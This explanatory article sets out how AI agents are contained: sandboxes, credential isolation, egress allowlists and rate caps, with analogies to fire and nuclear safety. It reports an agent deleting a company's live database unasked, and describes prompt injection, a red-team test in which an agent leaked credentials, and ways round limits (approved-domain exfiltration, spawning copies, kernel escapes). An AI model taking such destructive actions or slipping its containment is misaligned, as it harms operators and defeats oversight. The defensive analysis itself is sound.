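# Passive and active containment of autonomous AI agents

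## Agents, containment and the two kinds of fire protection

Containment, in AI safety, means limiting what an AI system can affect, so that the damage stays small when the system goes wrong. Training, by contrast, aims to make the system behave well in the first place. Containment matters most for AI agents, which act on computers and networks instead of only answering questions. Passive containment consists of limits that hold whether or not anyone has noticed a problem, such as a closed-off environment for running programs or a fixed ceiling on spending. Active containment starts only after a person or a program has detected misbehaviour, and then blocks an action, pauses the agent or shuts it down. Fire engineers also distinguish passive protection, such as fire-resistant walls, from active protection, such as sprinklers, and they have long experience of how each performs in real fires.

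### What an agent does

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running code or sending requests, over many steps without a person approving each one. A chatbot returns an answer and stops. An agent works in a loop, which Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes as planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting and repeating until the agent has finished the task or needs a person's input. (Anthropic develops the Claude models and several agents that run on them.)

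Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why an online shop's checkout page fails for some customers, and to fix it. The agent can read and change the project's files, and it has a shell, the command line through which a user can tell a computer to do almost anything. It also has credentials (passwords and access tokens) for the company's test server and code repository, and a network connection for looking up documentation and downloading software. It reads the error logs, searches the code, edits a few lines and runs the tests. Two still fail, so it tries another fix.

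According to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), the defining feature of an agent is that a language model determines the actions, their order and their number while the task is running, rather than following a sequence written beforehand. Two runs of the same task can take different paths, and a path can have a handful of steps or thousands. Later steps also use the results of earlier ones, so a log entry that the agent misreads in the first minute can still affect its edits an hour later.

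Anthropic breaks an agent down into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. The harness holds the instructions and guardrails the model works under, though many engineers also use the word for the software that runs the loop and carries out each action. The tools are the services the model can use, and the environment is where the agent runs, including the files and systems it can access there. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "action space" for everything within the agent's reach, including its permissions. A model that is nearly harmless in one company can therefore be dangerous in another.

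### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, sorts the security risks of agents by whether they start with the user, the model, or an outside attacker.

Users cause harm through malice or carelessness. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent that installs software patches across a company's machines. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. The programmer with the broken checkout page causes harm through carelessness when they lose patience with a security check and tell the agent to switch it off.

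Model misbehaviour is harm that nobody asked for. The same guidance warns that an agent ordered to maximise a server's uptime might disable security updates because they force restarts. A real case occurred on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small software company. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live customer database in nine seconds with a single call to the hosting provider Railway. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database, and according to Abdelwahab in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, it treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said that the backups were also gone. Railway says that they only looked unavailable and that it has since recovered all the data.

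This source of harm does not simply fade as models improve. Anthropic observes that less capable models misread situations and make obvious errors, while more capable ones make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often by getting around restrictions nobody thought to write down.

Outside attackers can reach an agent through what it reads. A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it reads as text, so a sentence in a document can work as a command. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In the standard example, an agent searching its user's inbox reads an email containing a command to ignore its instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger. For the coding agent, the command may be in a software package's README file, which can pass a malware check. Attackers can also use conventional methods against the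 harness and the other software around the model.

### How likely a failure is, and how large

The danger in all of these cases depends on how likely a failure is and how much damage one failure could do. An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the access it has.

The two need separate treatment, as an invented example shows. A company that runs 50,000 agent tasks a year, with a destructive mistake in one task out of 10,000, would expect five such mistakes a year. Better training might reduce that to one, but it would not change what the agent could reach at the time, which determines whether the mistake wipes a scratch folder or the customer records. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for agents, makes the same distinction between the underlying model, which determines the tendency to misbehave, and the available tools, which determine whether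 that tendency turns into harmful action.

PocketOS is a clear case of the second quantity. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the trouble began in staging, the copy of a system that programmers use for testing, and that Crane put more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model's decision. Railway issues access tokens with different levels of access, and the one on the programmer's machine gave access to everything in the account. With a token limited to the test environment, the agent could still have made the same mistake, but only on data that no customer needed. A person who deleted the same data through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the method the agent used had no such delay until Railway's engineers added one afterwards.

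Anthropic writes that training and other safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood of failure in its own products, while the blast radius grows with every gain in capability and access. By May 2026 the company routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. On a prompt injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 still succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5 to 6% of the time when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt.

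Containment aims to limit the damage an agent can do. *Containment Verification* (2026) draws a comparison with nuclear reactors, whose control rods drop by gravity when active control fails. The paper proposes to prove mathematically that the software between the model and the outside world enforces its rules whatever the model outputs. It argues that existing safety methods for agents all depend on some property of the AI, such as successful training. This is overstated, since many companies already run agents inside barriers that don't depend on any such property, but the paper is right that a barrier of this kind can work even if the training has failed.

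The barrier also makes the agent less useful. A coding agent can do little without files, a shell or a network, and *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the designer's central problem as finding the tightest limits under which the agent can still do its task.

### Supervising an agent and limiting it

In its May 2026 account, Anthropic distinguishes two ways to cap the damage an agent can cause. A company can supervise what the agent does, or it can limit what the agent is able to do.

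Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, first relied on supervision. It asked its user for permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved roughly 93% of these requests. That figure does not by itself prove carelessness, since most of what a coding agent tries to do is harmless and an attentive user would approve it. It is more telling that users paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that agents also generate intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report* that this makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does harm, which at PocketOS would have meant acting within nine seconds.

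The other approach puts boundaries around the agent. A sandbox is an execution environment that restricts which files, processes and networks a program can reach. Egress controls are rules on where outgoing traffic may go and what content or volume it may carry. If a password never enters the sandbox, the agent cannot leak it, whether the attempt came from a user, the model or an attacker. The main attraction of these limits is that they take effect without anyone first having to work out what is going wrong.

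Anthropic uses the word "containment" only for this second approach, but security agencies use it more broadly. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ask for built-in containment mechanisms that limit how far damage can spread, and for procedures to "detect, contain and recover" after an attacker has compromised an agent. They recommend isolating agents from one another and automatically cutting an agent's permissions when it does something unexpected. Isolation is in force from the start, whereas the automatic cut depends on detecting the unexpected behaviour, a weakness it shares with supervision even when no human is involved.

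### The first minutes of a fire

Buildings have both kinds of protection. A small office, for example, might have a fire wall across the middle, running from the ground to the roof. The corridor passes through the wall at a single fire door, which also resists fire and has a self-closing device. English building guidance, as quoted in Designing Buildings' *Self-closing device for doors*, requires such a device to close the door from any angle. Fire engineers use the term compartmentation for dividing a building with fire-resisting walls, floors and doors to keep a fire where it began. Every room also has a smoke detector and a sprinkler on the ceiling.

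Marysville Fire District's *How Home Fire Sprinklers Work* describes a sprinkler as a plug in a water pipe. Heat breaks a small glass tube or melts a piece of solder, the plug gives way, and water sprays over the area below. This happens at about 135 to 165°F (57 to 74°C), according to the City of Charleston's *How Fire Sprinklers Work*, and only the sprinkler nearest the fire opens. With some exceptions, neither smoke nor a smoke alarm sets off a sprinkler. Home sprinklers and the large majority of commercial ones respond to heat alone, according to the National Fire Sprinkler Association's *Do Fire Sprinklers Detect Smoke?* (2022).

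When a waste bin catches fire in the copying room, smoke rises to the ceiling and the detector sounds the alarm. The alarm has no effect on the fire, so the outcome depends on how the people in the building respond. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Choosing active and passive fire protection systems* notes that people who have experienced false alarms are quick to dismiss the next one. In hotels and shopping centres, they are less likely to leave until they see fire or smell smoke.

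Meanwhile, hot gas collects under the ceiling until the sprinkler above the bin reaches its activation temperature and opens. ASSP's *10 things safety professionals should know about fire sprinkler systems* explains that the time this takes depends on the ceiling height, the room temperature and the sprinkler's sensitivity. The water then falls on the fire whether or not anyone has reacted to the alarm. It is meant to hold the fire back before flashover, when nearly everything combustible in the room ignites at once.

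The fire wall does not have to react to the fire. It was already in place, and the door closer had shut the corridor door after the last person used it, so together they hold back heat and smoke from the copying room from the first minute. But they do not protect the copying room or anyone still in it. Compartmentation means accepting the loss of the part where the fire started in order to protect the rest, while a sprinkler can save that room as well, provided that it opens and has water.

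Both passive and active fire protection can be out of order without anyone knowing. For example, installers may run a new cable through the wall above a false ceiling and leave the hole unfilled, or contractors may turn off the sprinkler water during building work.

The coding agent's sandbox corresponds to the fire wall because it is in place before the task begins and confines damage to whatever is inside it. A program that reads the agent's commands and raises an alert corresponds to the smoke detector, and an automatic shutdown corresponds to the sprinkler. The analogy is imperfect, since a self-closing door counts as passive protection even though it moves. Sorting real measures into passive and active requires more precise criteria.

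Building regulators have long had to decide how far to rely on passive and active fire protection and how to combine them. A superseded version of the UK government's *Approved Document B frequently asked questions* explains that the English rules require fire-resisting subdivision, automatic suppression or both where reasonably necessary, and that some buildings need neither, depending on their size and use. Consulting-Specifying Engineer ranks passive systems as more reliable because moving parts and sensors add ways to fail. It still recommends both, since a sprinkler can hold a fire that would otherwise pass through an unfilled hole in a wall. Fire records can test this reasoning about reliability. Applying it to AI agents is harder because an agent, unlike a fire, might search for gaps in its containment.

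## How to tell a passive measure from an active one

Fire engineers use "passive" loosely. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Strike the Right Balance between Active and Passive Fire Protection* describes passive protection as needing no energised start and no motion to activate it, yet its examples include fire-rated doors. Consulting-Specifying Engineer includes even roll-down doors. This looseness does little harm in a building, where everyone can see what a door is. It matters more for AI agents because nearly every limit on an agent is software, and software that works like a wall can look much like software that works like a sprinkler.

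### Degrees of passivity in a reactor

Nuclear engineers had the same problem in the 1980s, when they described new reactor designs as "passive" without defining the word, or with conflicting definitions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) brought specialists together to settle the term, and they produced the IAEA's *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991). The IAEA's *Terms for Describing Advanced Nuclear Power Plants* (2023) says the 1991 document remains the most common reference for classifying passive components and systems.

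The specialists asked what a safety device needs to go from its normal state to its protective one. It needs a trigger, such as a signal or a change in pressure. It also needs power or some other force to make the change, and the means to keep working afterwards. They called a device passive if it meets all of these needs itself, and active if it depends on outside inputs. Because a device can be more or less self-contained, they divided the passive ones into four categories.

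| Category | Outside signal | Outside power | Moving parts | Moving fluid | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | No | No | Metal cladding around nuclear fuel |
| B | No | No | No | Yes | Cooling by natural circulation of air or water |
| C | No | No | Yes | Sometimes | Spring-loaded relief valve |
| D | Yes, to start it | No, only stored energy such as a battery | Sometimes | Sometimes | Control rods that drop by gravity after a trip signal |

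The IAEA calls category D "passive execution/active initiation" and excludes from it anything that a person has to start by hand.

An earlier draft had defined passive as having no moving parts, with a footnote for exceptions. The group readily agreed that a rupture disc, which bursts at a set pressure, should count as passive. Some members resisted including check valves, which let fluid through in only one direction, mainly because they doubted their reliability. The group decided to classify devices by how they work rather than by how reliable they are, since the reliability of either kind depends on how well it is engineered. The IAEA therefore warns that passive devices are not necessarily reliable and that deliberate human interference can still defeat them. It adds that active designs with variable controls can do their job more precisely.

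### The order of controls in a chemical plant

Chemical engineers sort safety measures into inherent, passive, active and procedural ones. Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, explains all four with a lawn mower. An inherent measure removes the hazard, as when the gardener uses a string trimmer, which has no blade. The mower's deck is passive because its presence alone keeps hands and feet away from the blade. Active measures detect an unsafe condition and bring the machine to a safe state, as the "dead man" switch does when it disengages the blade after the operator lets go of the handle. Procedural measures depend on people, such as training them to wear steel-toed shoes.

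Hendershot thinks measures usually, but not always, follow this order of reliability. According to the consultancy Primatech, the amended US rule on chemical accidents requires plant owners to consider measures in the same order. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed changes to the rule's provisions on this analysis in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026).

The counterpart for agents is to withhold the dangerous access altogether, as a narrower token would have done at PocketOS. For containment, this counts as a passive measure because it works without anyone having to notice a problem.

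### Two questions in one word

eCFR's US rule, *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (1994), as it stood in June 2026, defines passive measures as design features that work "without human, mechanical, or other energy input". It defines active measures as those that use energy "to detect and respond to process deviations". A fan that runs continuously to carry off fumes fits neither definition, because it uses energy but detects nothing.

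Sprinklers are hard to classify because they open without electricity or an outside signal, yet they respond to something going wrong. EPA's *What measures qualify as "passive mitigation"?* excludes sprinklers and valves from the passive class, on the ground that they need human, mechanical or energy input. Under the IAEA's scheme, however, a relief valve is passive, in category C, and a sprinkler fed from a raised water tank would presumably be too.

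People disagree about whether a measure is passive because they use the word to answer two different questions. One is whether a person or a system has to judge that something is wrong before the measure takes effect. The other is whether the measure has to change state, as a door does when it shuts. The answer to one doesn't determine the answer to the other, so there are four combinations.

| | Works without changing state | Has to change state |
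|---|---|---|
| No judgement that something is wrong | Fire wall; allowlist proxy | Self-closing fire door; rate cap; spending limit that halts the agent; session that expires unless renewed |
| Judgement that something is wrong | Classifier that screens every action; human who approves every step | Wet-pipe sprinkler; fire door that a magnet holds open until an alarm; automatic shutdown |

A person who approves every step belongs in the lower left cell. They make judgements, but refusing a step only leaves it on hold, where it already was. The same is true of a classifier (a program, often a language model, that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) if every action has to wait for its result.

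### Why judgement is the better criterion for agents

Energy use can't separate passive from active measures here, because a sandbox works only while a computer is running, and so every software limit would fail to be passive by the wording of the US rule. Change of state is a more informative criterion. It matters in machines because valves stick and springs corrode, and software can also fail to switch when it should. With an agent, however, the larger worry is that nobody will recognise the harm in time, since a harmful action may look entirely normal.

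In a controlled exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt that looked like routine work. Claude sent credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so a classifier had nothing unusual to catch. Anthropic concluded that only limits in the environment work in such a case, namely egress controls that block the transfer "regardless of intent" and file restrictions that prevent access to the credentials.

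A containment measure is passive if it works without anyone or anything judging that the agent is misbehaving, and active if it depends on such a judgement. Whether the measure has to change state does not affect this classification, but it matters for testing, because a cap that has never been reached may turn out not to work.

This criterion is also useful in practice because an operator can work out beforehand the most that a passive limit will let through, at least for the quantity it limits. With an active measure, that maximum depends on how soon a person or a system notices what the agent is doing.

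### Hard cases

An allowlist proxy is a program that all outgoing traffic has to pass through. It forwards a request only if the destination is on an approved list. It is passive because it applies the same rule to every request, without having to assess the agent.

A passive measure isn't necessarily sufficient. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, the proxy allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs. An outside party reported that files could leave by this route and end up in an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy had applied its allowlist exactly as written, but the allowlist itself was inadequate. Anthropic added a narrower rule, also passive, that forwards a request to those servers only if it carries the session's own token.

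A cap of 100 emails an hour is passive. It starts holding emails once the agent reaches the limit, but it is in place from the start and doesn't require anyone to suspect the agent. The same mechanism is active if it responds to a violation. *Attestation is All You Need*, a 2026 paper on agents that run on supercomputers, describes a system called AEGIS that lets an agent run at full speed until the system finds a violation. AEGIS then throttles the agent's processor and memory if the violation is minor, cuts off shared files if it is moderate, and suspends the job if it is severe.

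A spending limit that halts the agent at $50 is passive, even though it resembles an emergency stop, because it halts a well-behaved agent at the same point as a hijacked one. A program that revokes the agent's credentials when it detects fast spending is active if the operator uses fast spending as a sign of hijacking.

The session that expires unless renewed resembles the switch on the lawn mower, which Hendershot classes as active. Both stop something when a sign of continued human control is missing. But the expiry depends only on a clock and ends a harmless session as promptly as a harmful one, so it is passive by the criterion of judgement. If a person reviews the agent's work before renewing the session, that review is active, and the expiry stops the agent if the person forgets to do it. If a script renews the session automatically, the expiry limits very little. *Agent Operating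 Systems (AOS)* (2026) recommends that permissions be both time-bounded and revocable, which combines a passive limit with a means of active intervention on the same permission.

The wet-pipe sprinkler is harder to classify, but it is active because it depends on a judgement about whether there is a fire. That judgement is very simple, and the sprinkler's designers made it in advance. The pipes hold water under pressure, which UMass Lowell describes as discharging immediately from any sprinkler that heat has opened. The system has no electronics and its trigger is a fixed temperature, so one could reasonably call it a fixed rule like the rate cap. But engineers chose heat because it is evidence of a fire, and that evidence can be misleading. A smouldering fire can fill a room with smoke before the ceiling gets hot enough to open a sprinkler, and a badly placed heater can open one when there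 is no fire. The activation temperature also doesn't limit how much burns before the water comes, whereas a cap on emails counts what it limits.

A fire door held open by a magnet combines passive and active measures. *Door Release Mechanisms* (2025), from the Northern Ireland fire service (NIFRS), quotes British Standard BS 7273-4, which covers devices that hold open a self-closing door and release it on a fire signal. The door is a passive barrier once shut, but it blocks nothing while held open, and closing it in a fire normally depends on a person or device detecting the fire. The IAEA's category D fits the automatic part of this arrangement well.

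Aberystwyth University's *Electro Magnetic Door Holders Guidance* also requires such a door to close when its electricity supply fails. Engineers call this fail-safe, but the IAEA points out that the term is meaningful only for a stated kind of failure. The door is fail-safe against a power cut but not against a working detector that misses the smoke. An agent's network connection can have the same weakness if it closes whenever the monitoring program crashes but stays open when the program is running and misses a problem.

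Classifiers and human approvers are active measures even when they check every action from the beginning, because whatever they fail to recognise goes through. Anthropic says that the classifier-based auto mode in Claude Code catches roughly 83% of overeager actions before they execute, so about one in six gets through. Human approval is partly passive, because the agent waits if the approver doesn't respond.

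Exceptions can also make a passive limit depend on judgement. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply the sandbox to each command, and Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive malicious prompt or a tired user's click can get a command run without it. The first version of Cowork also had a sandbox, but no component had the authority to grant exceptions.

### Does every rule detect its violations?

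One objection is that a proxy detects forbidden destinations when it compares each destination with a list, and a rate cap of 100 emails detects the 101st. If these comparisons count as detection, every enforced rule is active, and only measures like unplugging the network cable are passive.

Passive and active measures have to get different things right. A passive measure can check whether a request's destination is on a list. The destination is written in the request, so any two people who look at it will agree on the answer. An active measure has to judge whether the request is part of a theft, which the request doesn't state. That depends on who wanted it, why, and what the recipient will do with the data, so someone or something has to infer the answer. *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It treats structural integrity as verifiable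 and leaves semantic safety, which concerns what an action means, to inference.

Relying on fixed properties limits what a measure can prevent. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) points out that a fixed rule on connections can stop an agent from reaching an unapproved destination, but not from sharing too much with an approved one. The paper proposes turning norms about what may be shared in which setting into checks that a point on the network can carry out. If this works, it would greatly extend passive limits, but only where the relevant facts are themselves fixed and observable. A rule that no medical record may go to an advertiser is easy to enforce if the records carry labels. If a language model has to decide which documents count as medical, the rule can still be enforced exactly, but the labels it relies on may be wrong.

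Passive and active measures are similarly hard to tell apart when an operator blocks every action that a classifier scores above 0.8. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) observes that fixed policy rules cannot handle such uncertain inputs unless someone sets ad hoc thresholds. The measure is still active even though its threshold makes it look like a rate cap, because a harmful action that scores 0.7 passes.

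Pattern matching is harder to classify. AEGIS has an optional layer that searches for known signs of prompt injection, and in a small synthetic test it raised the number of attacks detected from three out of four to all four. Such a filter is as fixed as any allowlist if its purpose is to ban certain strings of text, but it is a detector if its purpose is to stop prompt injection. In that case the strings are only evidence of an attack, and an attacker can word the next one differently. Whether a measure counts as passive therefore depends on what it is supposed to limit.

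Rules about whole sequences of actions can be enforced passively or actively. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a clinical agent that brings forward several patients' discharges. Each decision is justified, but together they violate the observation period that the care pathway requires. Checking each decision separately would miss the problem, but a program that kept a running total could enforce the requirement passively, because the requirement is written down and the discharges can be counted. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* describes cases with no such total to keep, such as an agent that gradually weakens a system's configuration through permitted changes. Catching that may require an active measure, such as a program that estimates whether the pattern is abnormal.

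## Structural limits on what an agent can reach and how fast

Passive limits restrict either an agent's reach, meaning the files, machines and services it can affect, or its speed, meaning how much it can do to them in a given time. A limit on reach might confine the coding agent with the broken checkout page to the project folder and the test server, and a limit on speed might hold it to 100 requests a minute.

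### Barriers around a running program

Programs access the disk and the network through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A process sandbox uses the kernel to limit which files, processes and connections an agent's command can reach. Before the command starts, the sandboxing software gives the kernel a list of what the command may use, and the kernel blocks every other request. Any program that the command launches inherits the same restrictions. The sandbox adds little delay because the command still runs directly on the user's machine. However, the command shares a kernel with everything else on that machine, so a single kernel bug may let it escape.

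A container gives a program its own file system, list of processes and network connection, as if it had a machine to itself. Ordinary containers still share the host's kernel, however, and *Tracekit Box* (2026), a paper on isolating agents, points out that a kernel bug in one container is therefore a bug in all. The sandboxing program gVisor reduces this exposure by adding its own kernel layer, which intercepts the container's system calls and controls what gets through to the host. A container running under gVisor limits the same things as a process sandbox, but leaves the agent much less of the host's kernel to attack.

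A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. Even an agent with full control of that kernel would still need a flaw in the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, to reach the host. Without such a flaw, the agent can reach only what is inside the virtual machine and whatever the operator has deliberately connected to it. *Tracekit Box* uses Firecracker, a hypervisor that imitates only a few hardware devices and starts a virtual machine within a few hundred milliseconds.

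Stronger isolation usually means slower starts and more memory use, according to *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), which describes sandboxes for training agents on a large scale. The delay hardly matters to a working agent, which spends most of its time waiting for the model. *Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Sequential file reads took 20 to 40% longer, but the model did not have to wait for them. *Airlock* (2026) compared running an agent in one virtual machine with splitting its software across two, and model calls took over 70% of the total time in both designs. Computing overhead is therefore seldom a good reason to choose a weak barrier for a single agent, though it adds up for a company that starts thousands of sandboxes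 at once.

### Files and credentials

An agent in a completely sealed virtual machine couldn't repair a checkout page, so the operator has to give it access to some files. A mount makes a folder on the host appear inside the agent's environment, and the operator can choose what the agent may do there. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic offers read-only access, read-write access, and read-write access without deletion. Read-only access prevents the agent from damaging the files but not from disclosing their contents. The no-delete mode prevents the agent from removing a file, but the agent can presumably still overwrite it with nonsense.

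An approved folder can contain a symbolic link, a small file that redirects to another location. If the software checks a path before following the link, the link can lead out of the folder. Anthropic therefore resolves links before checking the path.

Credentials can stay outside the agent's environment. In a common arrangement, the agent sends its request without a password to a program on the host, which adds the password and forwards the request. *Tracekit Box* likewise lets an agent use credentials that never enter its sandbox. Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the host's password store and gives the virtual machine a narrower token, which is valid for one session and can be revoked without affecting the user's login.

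This prevents an agent from copying a credential and an attacker from using it elsewhere later. It does not limit what the agent can do with the credential during the task. At PocketOS, the agent used an access token but did not steal it. If a program on the host had attached the same unrestricted token to every request, the agent could have deleted the database just as quickly. The token's permissions also have to be narrow.

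### Network destinations

An egress allowlist limits which outside services an agent can contact. A proxy checks each destination against the list, but this works only if the agent cannot bypass the proxy. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) describes a thorough version built to test how agents cope with restrictions. A firewall rule forces all of the agent's traffic through the proxy, which runs under an account the agent cannot control. The proxy forwards requests to 205 domains that software developers commonly need, plus the agent vendor's servers. It also looks up the IP address behind each approved name, in case the name leads to a forbidden machine.

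Segmentation divides an organisation's internal network into parts and allows only listed connections between them. A coding agent in the test segment can contact the test server but not the payment database, even if it finds the database's password in an old file. Segmentation limits how many internal machines the agent can reach from its starting point, and the same limit applies to anyone who takes over the agent.

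Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, assume that a leading AI company's measures include segmentation, along with caps on outgoing bandwidth to protect model weights. They found that public documents describe enforcement fairly fully but do not identify who writes the rules. This matters because each new connection between two segments may be reasonable by itself, but after a few years the accumulated exceptions may leave a boundary that separates very little.

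Agents are hard to confine this way because they need the network for ordinary work. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a process sandbox for Linux, describes the danger as a combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. It proposes splitting a task into stages with different limits, so that no stage both handles untrusted content and has network access. The coding agent needs the network to install a software package, for example, but can run the tests afterwards without it. The split helps only if the operator also controls what passes between stages.

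Every route by which an agent can reach the outside needs a limit, because restricting its web browser achieves little if it can still send email to anyone or run commands outside the sandbox. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four open-source agents that run on users' own machines. Only NemoClaw, which puts a whole agent inside a sandbox, had full network filtering. IronClaw had an allowlist for some of its tools, while OpenClaw and Nanobot had no network filtering.

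### Caps on speed and volume

Operators often enforce a rate cap with a token bucket. The bucket is a counter that holds at most *b* tokens and gains *r* tokens per unit of time, and any overflow is lost. Each action costs one token. If the bucket is empty, the action has to wait or fail. In any period of length *t*, the agent can therefore take at most

*b* + *rt*

actions. The bucket can't contain more than *b* tokens when the period begins, it gains at most *rt* during the period, and every action costs one. Aboul-Magd, in *T-Spec Examples for Audio-Video Bridging*, gives the same bound for network traffic.

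Suppose a company wants its agent to send no more than 100 emails in any hour. A bucket that holds 20 tokens and refills at 80 an hour meets this limit, since 20 + 80 = 100. If an attacker takes control of the agent while the bucket is full, they can send 20 emails at once and then one every 45 seconds, which makes 40 after 15 minutes, 100 after an hour and 660 after an eight-hour night. The refill accounts for 640 of those 660 emails, so the bucket size matters mainly in the first few minutes.

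A simpler cap allows 100 emails an hour and resets the count on the hour. The agent could still send 200 emails in a few minutes by sending 100 just before the reset and 100 just after it.

*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a textbook chapter on computer networks, describes three ways to handle an action that exceeds the limit. The system can delay it, drop it, or mark it and let it through, but only the first two contain an agent. Delaying disrupts legitimate work less than dropping, but the system must store the waiting actions. The chapter also shows how to combine two buckets, a small one that limits short bursts and a larger, slower one that limits the long-run average.

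The same rule can cap data, with one token per byte, or spending, with one token per cent. A fixed budget is a bucket that never refills, so an agent with a $50 limit has *b* = 50 dollars and *r* = 0.

A data cap protects large datasets much better than small ones. If an agent can send 5 megabytes at once and 1 megabyte a minute after that, it needs almost seven days to send a 10-gigabyte customer database, but it can send a list of passwords immediately. Similarly, no practical rate cap would have saved PocketOS's database, because the agent deleted it with a single call.

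Running copies of an agent multiplies the limit if each copy has its own bucket. According to the textbook chapter, *N* senders can together send *N* times the burst and sustain *N* times the rate. Ten copies of the email agent could send 200 emails at once and 800 an hour after that. Capping the number of copies restores a fixed limit only if a new copy doesn't get a full bucket when it replaces a finished one. Otherwise, an agent that can start and stop copies can get around the limit. Attaching one bucket to the company's email account is safer because all the copies have to share it.

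### The virus throttle

The use of rate caps for containment goes back to work on computer worms at Hewlett-Packard's research laboratories. In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Williamson observed that an infected machine tries to connect to as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can. A healthy machine makes fewer connections, mostly to machines it has contacted recently. Antivirus programs of the time looked for the code of known viruses, so people had to analyse each new virus before the programs could detect it, and by then it had spread. Williamson proposed slowing connections to new machines, whatever program was making them.

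In *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, Twycross and Williamson (2003) built such a throttle and tested it on real worms. The throttle kept a list of the five most recently contacted machines and allowed connections to them immediately. It queued connections to any other machine and released one destination per second. This was effectively a token bucket for new destinations, with a burst of at most five and a refill rate of one per second. A user who opened an unfamiliar website might wait a second, but the researchers who tried the throttle on their own machines reported no loss of performance.

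The throttle stopped the Nimda worm in a quarter of a second, after a single connection had got out, but that result depended on an addition to the original idea. Twycross and Williamson had found that the queue on a healthy machine rarely grew beyond a handful of requests, so they treated a queue of 100 as a sign of a worm and blocked all further connections at that point. This cut-off is an active measure. The passive delay alone would have slowed Nimda from about 120 attempts a second to one, which over 20 minutes is roughly 1,200 attempts instead of 144,000.

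Throttling only some machines worked poorly. On a test network of 16 machines with no throttles, Nimda infected every machine in just over 20 minutes. It took no longer when a quarter or half of the machines had throttles. When three quarters had them, the worm reached only about half the network in that time, and when all of them did, it did not spread. A throttle stops its own machine from infecting others but does not protect it from infection, so a few machines without throttles can still spread the worm.

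The throttle disrupted normal use so little because the worm depended on something that normal users hardly ever did. Some agents can be limited in a similar way. A support agent that handles 15 customers an hour has no need to open 5,000 customer records, and a cap of 30 records an hour would have almost no effect on its work. But a research agent may visit hundreds of unfamiliar websites as part of its job, so its normal and harmful behaviour can't be told apart, at least by the number of new connections.

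### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic's products combine these measures. In claude.ai, the company's chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The container's file system lasts for one session and includes none of the files on the user's computer. This design means the agent can do very little damage, but it also rules out most of what a programmer would want from an agent. The container is mainly meant to protect Anthropic's own systems, and its customers from each other.

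Claude Code runs on the programmer's machine, where the useful files are. After users grew careless about its permission requests, Anthropic added a process sandbox that lets the agent read files but write only inside its workspace, and blocks network access by default. Permission prompts fell by 84% because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that the sandbox made safe enough. This figure measures interruptions, not attacks prevented, though users may consider the remaining requests more carefully. Because the sandbox allows reading, the network restriction is the main protection for a password file elsewhere on the disk. A company can also block the agent from reading that file.

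Cowork is for office workers, and Anthropic does not expect them to judge whether a shell command is safe. The company therefore confines the agent with the strongest of its barriers, a virtual machine that contains nothing from the user's computer except a folder the user chooses and a settings folder.

The first version also ran the agent's control loop inside the virtual machine. If the machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, so Anthropic moved the loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still limits that code's access to files and the network.

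Anthropic also moved the local connectors out of the virtual machine. These are programs on the user's computer that link the agent to other software, and they were moved partly because some of them had to work with databases and other programs on the host. This is a larger exception because the virtual machine no longer limits what a connector can do, and Anthropic lets administrators decide which ones to allow. As a side effect, the virtual machine's isolation hides the agent's activity from the security software of the user's company.

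### An approved destination as a way out

In Cowork, a user's files could reach a stranger's account on Anthropic's own servers because the proxy checked where traffic was going but not whose account would receive it.

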